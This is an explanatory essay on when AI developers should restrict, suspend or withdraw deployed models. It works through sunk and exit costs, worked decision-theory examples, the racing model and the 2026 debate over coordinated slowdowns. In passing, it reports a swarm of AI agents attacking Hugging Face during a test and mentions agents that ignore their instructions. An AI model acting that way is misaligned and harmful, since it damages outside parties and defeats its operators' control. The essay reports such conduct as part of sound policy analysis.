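# When an AI developer should withdraw from a deployment it has heavily committed to

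## What withdrawal involves and what makes a developer committed

On 12 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic received a US government order restricting access to Claude Fable 5, a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and cut off every customer the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A developer can therefore switch off a widely used model within a day, but deciding to do so is harder. Developers sometimes learn that a product, customer or use in which they have invested heavily is dangerous or hard to defend. They must then choose whether to carry on, restrict it, suspend it or withdraw. When should they withdraw, and what would make them do it in time?

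A deployment is an AI model in use. It may be a chatbot open to the public, a system built for a single customer such as an army, or a model that other companies' software calls over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Withdrawal means ending a deployment, or one customer's access to it, with no date set for restoring it. A suspension switches a deployment off temporarily while the developer investigates or repairs a problem. The interruption to Fable 5 counts as a suspension because Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). A rollback replaces a model's current version with an earlier one.

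### From small restrictions to full removal

A developer can take many measures between doing nothing and withdrawing completely. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) use that term for steps that limit access to a model already in use. They sort these steps into five groups: limits on users, limits on frequency of access, limits on capabilities or features, limits on uses, and shutdown. The table adapts their taxonomy and lists rollback, suspension and withdrawal separately.

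| Action | What the developer does | What users keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on users | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only an approved list | Normal service for those still admitted |
| Limit on volume | Caps the number of prompts, automated calls, users or applications | The same model, in smaller amounts |
| Limit on features | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can handle at once, or turns off customers' ability to retrain it | A weaker or narrower model |
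| Limit on uses | Forbids high-stakes applications, or stops the model from operating other software | Service for the permitted uses |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back | An older model |
| Suspension | Switches the model off while it investigates or repairs | Nothing, for a time |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model off the market, or ends a customer's access, with no date of return | Nothing, unless a substitute exists |

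Besides removal from the market, O'Brien and colleagues list decommissioning, in which the developer destroys the model along with its data and systems, and a moratorium on redeployment until independent reviewers approve it. Their taxonomy doesn't list rollback separately. They treat it mainly as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose service.

A developer can combine these measures, as the paper shows with invented incidents. In one, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, and users discover that the higher limit makes autonomous agents practical. Some of those agents are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company keeps the model available to everyone but restores the old cap for all except safety-critical customers on an approved list, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap again some months later.

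In a contrasting incident, attackers use a leaked rival model to devise prompts that defeat a company's filters, and the company cannot patch the filters fast enough. It considers serving only an approved list of users but decides against it because the attackers could break into those accounts. Instead, it removes all access, retrains its defences and later restores service. The paper calls this "full market removal", but because service is restored, it is a suspension in the sense given above.

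These are thought experiments, so they don't show how often partial measures fail. They do show that a partial measure depends on the developer being able to tell the harmful users or uses from the rest. When it can, a narrow restriction prevents the same harm as a shutdown and disrupts everybody else much less. O'Brien and colleagues want these narrower options available partly so that developers will act early, as a precaution. They say less about the opposite risk, that a developer that wants to stay can always find one more restriction to try instead of withdrawing. Small restrictions also cause disruption. For example, if the developer shortens the text that a model can handle, every application that sends longer prompts breaks.

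### What publishing the weights rules out

All of this assumes that the developer controls access to the model. Anyone with enough computing power and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot block people who run their own copies, cap their volume, impose filters, force a rollback, or suspend or withdraw the model. It can switch off the copy on its own servers and stop issuing new versions, but the other copies will keep working. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models and leave such models out of their framework. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) treats this lack of control as an advantage for customers, recommending open models to readers tired of forced migrations because a model on one's own server never gets retired.

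Theft has the same effect as publication, because the developer cannot control a stolen copy. A business partner that holds the weights is an intermediate case, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to require the partner by contract to follow the developer's shutdown decisions. The word "largely" is needed because most large-scale AI deployments run on computing clusters that cloud companies own, so a host could find and shut down a harmful deployment of an open model even though the developer could not. This would catch large operations but do little about a model small enough to run on private hardware.

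### Why withdrawal is harder than holding back

Two other decisions resemble withdrawal. Withholding means not releasing a model that users don't yet have. Pausing training means delaying or interrupting the training of a new model. Anthropic did both in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

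A developer that holds back a model can lose some of its lead over competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping its Mythos model back from February to June. Investors seemed untroubled when Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock the same day, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay.

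But the public had not yet come to rely on the models that Anthropic kept back, whereas withdrawal takes away something people already use and have arranged their work around. Withdrawal is also much more visible, since customers can verify it at once when their software stops working. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can verify the training delay, because both the original date and the new one come from Anthropic.

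Developers often withdraw models, and notice and a replacement make these withdrawals manageable. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that OpenAI set 23 December 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT. Even with notice and a replacement, some users complained bitterly, and one announced plans to cancel a paid subscription. TecAdmin lists dozens of such retirements at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google up to the spring of 2027. After the retirement date, calls to the old model fail or, for some Google models, go to a newer one that behaves differently and has a different price. Withdrawal is harder when a developer finds a serious danger, because it may have no time to give notice. If the trouble lies in the use itself, the developer also has no replacement to offer, because a better model for the same purpose would not help.

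### What ties a developer to a deployment

Several things bind a developer to a deployment, and each involves both sunk costs and exit costs. A sunk cost is money, time or reputation that has already been spent and can't be recovered. An exit cost is one that withdrawal would create, such as refunds, broken contracts or harm to people who depend on the system. Only exit costs belong in the decision, because the developer can avoid them by staying, at least for now, while sunk costs remain whether it stays or leaves.

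The money a developer has spent on training, engineering and testing is sunk. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and no later decision can recover those hours. Exit costs include the revenue the product would still have earned and the loss of customers who switch to a rival during the outage and stay there. Computing hardware is neither a sunk cost nor an exit cost, since it can run another model. TechRadar reports that OpenAI says it is retiring GPT-5.6 to free computing power for newer models. A developer should subtract this kind of saving from the exit costs.

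The effort of negotiating contracts and adapting the product to the customer is sunk, while the penalties for breaking those contracts are exit costs. The developer partly determines these exit costs when it signs. Service agreements may promise refunds or credits, a minimum uptime, or a deadline for repairs. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for extraordinary cases, because a repair deadline could push a developer to put a dangerous model back into service.

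Withdrawal probably does the most harm by cutting off users and businesses that depend on the system, and most of that harm falls on people other than the developer. What the developer spent on winning those customers is sunk, but their losses can still be avoided if the service continues. After the Fable 5 shutdown, The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for the model in internal tools, sales platforms, customer workflows and code-management systems, and to disable or reroute whatever called it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries.

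Dependence also grows with time. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta shut down Galactica, a language model, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither yet had significant dependants, and they worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw models that others depend on more heavily. If they are right, a developer that waits for certainty will find it harder to withdraw. Early withdrawals such as Tay's are then weak evidence of how a company would behave with a product three years old.

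Public promises are harder to classify as sunk costs or exit costs. If a developer has vouched for a product that turns out to be unsafe, the loss of reputation is sunk to the extent that the flaw would come out anyway. Only the additional damage from leaving is an exit cost, for instance when the developer had promised customers that the service would continue. A developer can reduce that damage by announcing in advance that it may retire a product. OpenAI has told users that it will generally retire models two generations old, so retiring a model on that schedule doesn't break a promise.

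The distinction between sunk costs and exit costs also applies to the careers of people within the company. The years that a manager or a research team put into a product are sunk. Losing position, budget or standing when the product closes is an exit cost for them, but it may not harm the company or the public. This is a problem when the people who would lose out also advise on whether to withdraw.

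Relations with governments can also commit a developer. The work of winning an agency's trust is sunk, while the loss of its business and any retaliation are exit costs that can reach well beyond the contract in dispute. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow Claude for "all lawful uses". The government afterwards placed the company on a supply-chain blacklist, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5*.

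### A dangerous system or an indefensible use

That dispute was over how the customer wanted to use the model. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic refused to allow its model to be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A developer can leave because the system is dangerous, meaning that it fails or that people can use it to cause serious harm the safeguards don't stop. It can also leave because the customer or the use is indefensible, even though the system works as designed. Both reasons can apply at once, as when a model is too unreliable for a weapon that many people would oppose even if it were reliable.

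A dangerous model and an indefensible use call for different actions. A dangerous model tends to put every customer at risk, and the developer may be able to repair it, so a rollback or suspension makes sense as a first step. An indefensible use concerns one customer or one purpose, and repairing the model won't make it acceptable, so the fitting response is to forbid the use or end that customer's access while continuing to serve everyone else. The evidence also differs. Engineers can test whether a filter works, but whether a use is legitimate is a matter of judgement, and in a contested deployment the staff, the public, a government or the people affected disagree about it.

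Some withdrawals happen for neither reason. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a plan to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, on 12 November because a rival developer, SpaceXAI, had acquired it (Moon, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, 2026). The plan shows that a developer will consider dropping a prominent customer, with about eleven weeks' notice, when doing so serves its commercial interests.

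### Who can decide

The developer is rarely the only party able to end a deployment. A customer can stop using the system, and a court can order a deployment to end or set aside a government's order against it. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they resell, according to TecAdmin, so one supplier may drop a model while another still offers it. In an emergency, the developer needs the host's cooperation. Amazon's cloud division confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 in all regions, The Indian Express reported.

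Governments can compel a shutdown. The National Law Review reports that the June order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order covered only foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, but Anthropic disabled the model for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. How many people lost access therefore depended on the company's ability to tell users apart as well as on the government's decision.

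## Decision theory: when leaving is better than staying

A developer deciding whether to withdraw should compare what would happen if it stayed with what would happen if it left. Sunk costs are the same either way, so they should not affect the decision. Steele (1996) sets out this textbook doctrine. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer found that people often count sunk costs anyway.

For a system that might cause a serious accident, the comparison takes four numbers. Let B be the net benefit of running the system for another year, p the probability of an accident in that year, H the cost of the accident, and X the exit cost. On average, staying is worth B − pH and leaving is worth −X. Leaving is better when

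p > (B + X) / H

### An invented example

Suppose a company sells an AI system that helps run chemical plants. All the figures here are invented. The company has spent $400 million on the system and expects $120 million in net revenue from it next year. Withdrawal would cost $50 million in refunds and disruption, and an accident would cost $3 billion. Including the lost revenue, leaving would cost $170 million, so it is better than staying once the chance of an accident exceeds 170/3,000, or about 5.7%.

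A manager who thinks of withdrawal as throwing away the $400 million will add that sum to the cost of leaving, which raises the threshold to 570/3,000, or 19%. A company that counts only the harm it will pay for itself makes a larger error. If $600 million of the damage falls on the company and the rest on workers, neighbours and insurers, its threshold is 170/600, or about 28%. Counting the $400 million is a mistake even from the shareholders' point of view, but ignoring the other $2.4 billion may benefit them, which makes that error harder to correct.

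Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, derive the same gap in a model with one developer and many households. The developer keeps its product on the market if the price covers its own exposure to the harm, while a planner acting for everyone also counts every household's exposure. The developer therefore keeps some products that the planner would withdraw. Making the developer liable for all the damage closes the gap only if it judges the risk as society does. A company liable for the full $3 billion would still stay if it believed the risk was 4% when it was really 11%. The model assumes, plausibly, that developers are more optimistic than society. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the decision to deploy under competition and finds that the gap between private and social thresholds widens as the losses from ruin grow.

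### Finding out before deciding

Companies seldom know p. Suppose a company thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, and a month's investigation would show which. The average is 11%, well above the 5.7% threshold, so if the company had to choose today between staying for the year and leaving for good, it should leave. But it can also investigate first, with the system running or switched off.

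| Choice | Calculation, in $ million | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue for the year | 120 − 11% of 3,000 | −210 |
| Withdraw permanently now | −50 | −50 |
| Inquire for a month while live, then decide | 10 − 27.5 + 5 | −12.5 |
| Inquire for a month under suspension, then decide | −12 + 5 | −7 |

The 5 in the last two rows is the average result if the company makes the better choice after the inquiry. If the risk is 2%, the company runs the system for the following year and expects to earn $120 million, minus $60 million in expected harm. If the risk is 20%, it leaves and pays $50 million. A live month earns $10 million but carries a twelfth of the yearly risk, which costs $27.5 million on average. A suspended month carries no risk and costs $12 million in refunds and disruption.

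Without an inquiry, the best available result is −$50 million. An instant, free inquiry would raise that to +$5 million, so it is worth up to $55 million to the company. This is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A company that counts only its own $600 million of harm would rather stay than pay to leave, even at a 20% risk, so it has no financial reason to investigate.

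The calculation is crude because it gives every outcome a dollar value, ignores discounting, spreads the risk evenly over the year and allows at most one accident. It also assumes that withdrawal removes the danger, although a rival may take over the customers and have the same accident. The month of inquiry comes before the year that the other figures cover. Including it in that year changes the last two results to about −$15 million and −$9.5 million but does not change their order.

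Two other simplifications matter more. The example counts harm to everyone, but the only benefit it counts is the company's revenue. If the plants gained $130 million a year beyond what they pay, the threshold would rise to 10%. The example also assumes that staying avoids the exit cost, but staying may only postpone it. If the company must pay the same $50 million whenever it leaves, the threshold falls to about 4%.

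The ranking of the four choices is also fairly easy to overturn. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change | Best choice |
| --- | --- |
| Suspension costs more than $17.5 million a month | Inquire while live |
| The average risk is below about 8.8% a year, for instance because the 20% case has only a one-in-three chance | Inquire while live |
| The fault shows up only in real use | Inquire while live |
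| The accident would cost more than $8.5 billion | Withdraw now, since even a 2% risk is too high |
| The inquiry gives the wrong answer more than about 16% of the time | Withdraw now |
| The inquiry takes longer than about four and a half months | Withdraw now |

### Whether the danger shows only in use

The fault that appears only in real use deserves more attention, because it gives a developer its best argument for investigating without switching anything off. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a two-period model around it. AI brings a benefit b in each period and, with probability μ, a larger damage d. The more widely people use the AI, the likelier it is that any damage comes to light, and full use reveals it for certain. If a planner can then stop, full use in the first period is worth

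b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight on the second period. The last term is the benefit of carrying on after a clean first period. The whole is positive when μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (The January 2024 version prints a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its own payoff.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a planner who expected to learn nothing would accept a 25% chance of damage, and one who learns from use would accept about 39%.

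If adoption is irreversible, there is again a case for caution, and a planner may choose partial use or none. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt such technologies gradually while it learns about the risks. Gans attributes the disagreement to their assumption that society learns over time whether or not anyone uses the technology.

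When a deployment is already under suspicion, the decision depends on whether engineers can reproduce the fault offline. They can use records of what the system did while it was live, an advantage that neither model includes. If they still need to observe real use, a trial on a limited group can be enough, depending on how much information a small sample yields, as Guerreiro and colleagues show. In the chemical plant example, keeping a tenth of the customers for the month and suspending the rest gives about −$7.6 million if costs and risk shrink in proportion, which is nearly as good as full suspension. The argument that developers can only learn by running the system therefore supports running it for some customers, but rarely for all of them.

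### Dixit's model of exit

A company can be right to stay in a business that is losing money. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, models a firm whose selling price changes randomly and which must pay to enter the market and to leave it. Dixit finds two trigger prices, one for entering and one for leaving. The entry price is above the running cost plus interest on the entry cost, and the exit price is below the running cost minus interest on the exit cost.

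In an invented example, running costs are $100 million a year, entry costs $400 million, exit costs $50 million and the interest rate is 5%. An outsider will enter only if revenue exceeds $120 million a year. A firm already in the market will stay at least until revenue falls to $97.5 million, because the $50 million exit cost is equivalent to $2.5 million a year in interest. At revenue of $98 million, the active firm stays despite losing $2 million a year, while the outsider stays out. Uncertainty widens the gap between the entry and exit thresholds, since revenue may recover and a firm that had left would have to pay $400 million to return. Economists call this dependence on past position hysteresis, and Dixit finds it significant even when sunk costs are small.

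The $400 million matters here because the firm might have to spend it again to return after leaving. A manager making the sunk-cost error counts the money because the firm has already spent it. If returning were free, Dixit's firm would have no such reason to endure losses, but that manager would be just as reluctant to leave.

The argument is weaker for most AI developers because a company that switches off a model can keep the weights and bring the model back without retraining it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Customers, contracts and regulatory approvals may be harder to recover, and for a product built around one government client they may make up most of the investment.

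The bigger difference is that Dixit's firm can wait because leaving later still stops its losses, whereas a developer that waits with a dangerous system switched on may have an accident that leaving can't undo. A developer therefore has reason to wait when it is unsure about future revenue, but when it is unsure whether the system is dangerous, it has reason to find out, preferably with the system off. An executive who wants to "keep our options open" may be confusing these two kinds of uncertainty.

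Dixit's result does not hold for every kind of investment, either. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, studies research projects with unpredictable outcomes and finds that a firm may do best to abandon one quickly, sometimes while it still expects a profit.

### Why outsiders can't easily tell patience from error

The fact that a company persists with a failing product does not show why it persists. O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, note that option theory and the sunk-cost fallacy make similar predictions. In a large sample of public corporations leaving lines of business, they found that uncertainty discouraged exit only where the sunk costs of entering and leaving were sizeable, as option theory predicts. They argue that rational patience should therefore be the default explanation for staying, which seems too strong. Their data can show that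 firms on the whole behave as if they valued options, but not that a particular firm has a good reason to stay. The options they consider also concern profits, not accidents.

A manager may also continue a bad project to protect his reputation, because stopping would reveal something about his ability (Kanodia and colleagues, 1989). This is rational for the manager but can be bad for everybody else.

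Past spending can also reasonably influence a decision. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) list information, reputation, and limits on money and time as reasons. For instance, a firm that has used up its funds may be unable to start a replacement. These reasons fit the rule because they all concern future consequences. The philosopher Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, goes further, arguing that people may reasonably carry on so that their lives don't look like a story of misfortune. That may be a good enough reason to finish a half-written novel, but it is a poor reason to leave a chemical plant's neighbours at risk.

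Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, point out that no result ever proves that a project cannot succeed, because its managers can always propose more time, another technical approach or a different market. The freedom to stop has value only if somebody will use it, and that takes fixed criteria for failure and a date for the decision, both of which an outsider can look for. In the chemical company's case, continuing with a live inquiry is better than withdrawing immediately for about three months. If the company is still "monitoring the situation" in the fifth month, with no result due, it has waited longer than the answer was worth. Adner and Levinthal admit that rigid criteria also have a drawback, because a firm may abandon a project that has failed at its original purpose but turned up something else of value.

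### Harms that an average hides

Expected cost is a poor measure of some irreversible losses, such as deaths in an accident or the spread of a dangerous capability. *Metis AI* (2026) cites Arrow and Fisher's 1974 result that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, preserving the ability to choose differently has a value of its own, which a one-off calculation leaves out. Suspending a deployment usually preserves that ability, since the developer can still restore the system or remove it. This is a reason to prefer suspension when its expected cost is close to that of the alternative.

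A separate difficulty is that the people living next door to the plants didn't consent to the risk and may not benefit, whereas the owners accept some risk in return for a benefit. Guerreiro and colleagues make a similar distinction between harm to a product's own users, which households can avoid by not buying it, and harm from other people's use, which they can't avoid. Their measure of welfare still adds up everyone's gains and losses, on the grounds that payments could produce any distribution society wanted, but payments can't compensate a neighbour who has died.

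One response is to give more weight to harm suffered by people who never consented. If the company counts the $2.4 billion of outside damage twice, the threshold falls from 5.7% to about 3.1%, though the weight of two doesn't follow from decision theory. Another response is to rule out some harms regardless of revenue. This rule works better for an indefensible use than for a dangerous system, because the company doesn't need to estimate the probability of a harm that the customer is paying for.

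Withdrawal can itself hurt people who never agreed to it. Suppose the chemical plants can't run safely without the system, and switching it off overnight would do $500 million of damage. The threshold for leaving rises to 620/3,000, about 21%, and at a known risk of 20% the company would do slightly better to stay for the year (−$480 million) than to leave at once (−$500 million). A planned exit could be better than either. If three months' notice lets the plants prepare and cuts the damage to $100 million, leaving costs about $220 million, including the risk the company runs in the meantime. A high exit cost is therefore often a stronger reason to leave slowly than to stay.

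### The precautionary threshold

Some people would rather base the decision on a precautionary threshold than on a developer's estimate of p. Above this level of risk, the developer must take protective action even though the danger is unproven. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes such a threshold in the debate over whether AI systems might be sentient, with no precautions required below it and proportionate ones required above it. A threshold is attractive because estimates of rare disasters are poor, the people making them often want to stay, and a company risking other people's lives doesn't make such decisions often enough for the outcomes to average out.

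The standard objection to a precautionary threshold is that it ignores what people lose when a developer withdraws a useful product. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats AI regulation as an international obligation, cites the criticism that the strong form of the precautionary principle discounts the benefits of innovation more heavily than the risks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly notes that if safety were the only goal in developing artificial general intelligence, developers could easily achieve it by building nothing, but that would also give up the benefits.

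In the example, a company with a fixed threshold of 1% would close the system at a known risk of 2%, even though keeping it open would be worth $110 million more. But if the accident would cost $30 billion, the ordinary rule gives a threshold of about 0.6%, so 1% is too lax. No single percentage suits every deployment, because the threshold should be lower when the possible harm is greater and higher when withdrawal would destroy more value.

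Defenders of precaution mostly accept some weighing of costs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that the Rio Declaration, the 1992 statement of environmental principles, asks states not to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* says the precautionary principle requires only relatively cheap policies. On that reading, precaution supports a $12 million suspension more readily than permanent withdrawal.

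It also raises a harder objection, that under deep uncertainty nobody can say on which side of the threshold a case falls. Precaution then has to be a rule for how to treat the doubt. Suppose the risk to the plants is either 1% or 8%, equally likely, and no inquiry can settle which. The average of 4.5% is below the 5.7% threshold, so the ordinary rule favours staying, but a company that plans for the worse case leaves. Leaving would cost $140 million if the risk turned out to be 1%, while staying would cost $70 million on average if it turned out to be 8%, so staying is still better financially. The case for leaving has to rest on the fact that the $70 million is an average across many years in which nothing happens and one in which people die. Whether that is enough is a moral question, and people living near the plants might answer it differently from the company.

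### Which action fits which case

Withdrawal fits best when even an optimistic estimate of the risk is above the threshold, when no feasible inquiry would change the decision, or when the use itself is the harm. If a sudden exit would endanger people, the developer should set a withdrawal date and help them prepare, unless waiting is more dangerous. Suspension suits a developer that doesn't know whether the risk is above the threshold, can find out within weeks without live users, and can restore the system easily. Staying is right when the risk, including all harm to others, is below the threshold. It can also be right during a short inquiry, with only as many users as the inquiry needs, if the fault appears only in use and any harm would be limited.

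Repair could both save the product and protect the public. Suppose the company finds that the risk is 20% and that a $20 million fix, made during a month's suspension, would reduce it to 3%. The expected result is −$2 million, compared with −$50 million for withdrawal. But if the fix fails unnoticed and the risk stays at 20%, the expected result is −$512 million. Repair is therefore better than withdrawal only if the chance of such a failure is below about 9%, and the engineers who propose the fix may not be the best people to estimate that chance.

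## Arguments for staying: rivals, influence and politics

The chemical plant calculation assumed that the danger ends when the company withdraws. Developers who want to stay often reply that a rival would take over the customers and might run a worse system. They also argue that they can influence a customer only while they supply it, and that they would lose a government's goodwill by leaving. Each can be a good reason to stay, but only if certain facts are true, and usually the developer is the one claiming that they are.

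### When a rival takes over

Let H(own) be the harm a developer expects its system to do, H(rival) the harm a rival's system would do if it took over all of the same use, and s the share of the use that the rival actually takes over. Leaving then avoids

H(own) − s × H(rival)

The table sets H(own) at 100.

| Share the rival takes over (s) | Harm avoided if the rival is equally risky | Harm avoided if it is 1.5 times as risky | Rival's risk at which leaving makes no difference |
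| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 70 | 55 | 3.3 times |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 20 | −20 | 1.25 times |
| 1.0 | 0 | −50 | Equal |

If the rival takes 80 percent of the customers, leaving reduces harm by 20 percent when the rival is equally risky and increases it by 20 percent when the rival is 1.5 times as risky. If the rival is no riskier, leaving never adds harm, even when the rival takes every customer. "Somebody else would do it" therefore shows only that leaving achieves little. A developer that claims leaving would increase harm has to show that the rival is riskier, and by how much.

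The effect of leaving also depends on how long a rival takes to replace the developer. Suppose the rival needs three months to offer a substitute and then takes over 80% of the use. Its share averages 60% over the first year, so even if it is 1.5 times as risky, leaving avoids 10% of the harm expected from staying that year.

A company that subtracts the harm a rival would cause in its place should also subtract the benefits the rival would provide. Suppose a competitor with the same accident risk takes over 80% of the chemical plants. Withdrawal then prevents only a fifth of the expected harm and eliminates only a fifth of the $120 million in revenue, because the competitor earns the rest. The threshold for leaving rises from 5.7% to about 12% if the company makes both adjustments, and to 28% if it adjusts the harm but still counts all of its own lost revenue.

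To estimate s, a developer can look at where its customers went during past outages, which other suppliers they have tested, and whether those suppliers' terms permit the use. The estimate should measure the share of the dangerous use, which may differ from the share of customers. Most users of a chatbot could switch within days, but if the danger comes from an ability that no other model has, the dangerous use can't move elsewhere until a rival catches up, which may not take long. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

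The rival's risk is harder to estimate. The developer would need results from the same tests on both systems, or the number of incidents on each for a similar amount of use. It usually can't examine the rival's safeguards as closely as its own, and it has a financial incentive to conclude that the rival is riskier. Two developers can each believe that the other is 1.5 times as risky and both stay for that reason, although at least one of them must be wrong.

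Amodei (2026) gives some grounds for doubting such comparisons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, he wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own. He also proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Evaluators with this access to several companies could compare them much better than any one of the companies could. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the access has so far fallen short of the promise, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

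The replacement argument is weakest when the use itself is indefensible, because it would excuse supplying almost anything that someone worse was willing to supply. A rival may also hesitate to take over a contract that another company has just publicly refused.

### The racing model

The replacement calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but rivals may become more or less careful when a competitor leaves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster.

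Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, even its own, each will choose

safety level = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone.

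With five teams, enmity e = 1 and µ = 2, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. By the model's rules, if one team then takes every precaution while the other four carry on as before, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 3%, and the chance of disaster falls only to about 58%. If it drops out instead and the others don't react, the chance of disaster stays at 60%, since one of the four will win with the same precautions. The risk falls to 50% only after the four adjust to having fewer competitors, which raises their safety level to 0.5. Halving the enmity while all five stay in the race would reduce the risk more, to 20%.

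It also matters which team leaves. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable one wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second divided by e. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.6, 1.3 and 0.7, with e = 1. The leader's safety level is 0.3. If the second team leaves, the leader faces less competition and its safety level rises to 0.9. If the third leaves, nothing changes. If the leader leaves, the new leader's safety level is 0.6, which is also an improvement. But the effect of the leader's departure depends on the gaps between the teams. With capabilities of 1.6, 0.9 and 0.8, it would cut the safety level from 0.7 to 0.1, because the remaining two teams would be closely matched.

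That last case is the model's best support for a developer that says it must stay in front. But the model assumes that all teams have the same motives. The leader is careful because it has a comfortable lead, and any other team with that lead would be just as careful. A developer therefore can't use the model to show that it is more responsible than its rivals.

The model also describes a single race with one winner, whereas many AI products are in use at once, and a developer that withdraws one usually stays in the race. The racing argument applies to a deployment only if the developer's position in the race depends on it, for instance because it brings in much of the money for training new models. Armstrong and colleagues also find that having fewer teams can increase the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, because the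 winner is then more likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing together

If slowing alone achieves little, the obvious remedy is for all the companies to slow together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone held back.

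In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask for a pause. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

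Amodei's September essay went further and argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators whether or not others did. Next, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The last step was coordination with authoritarian governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support.

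Competition law is one obstacle to the second step. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. But Andrew Ferguson, the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that the public should be deeply suspicious of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while calling for new rules, according to Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*. An agreement among rivals to sell less of something can look like a cartel, so a developer that coordinates a withdrawal with its competitors could face the same suspicion.

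Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected the call for a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each developer has the responsibility and the incentive to go at a safe pace, because customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm they cause. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other developers to do the same (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

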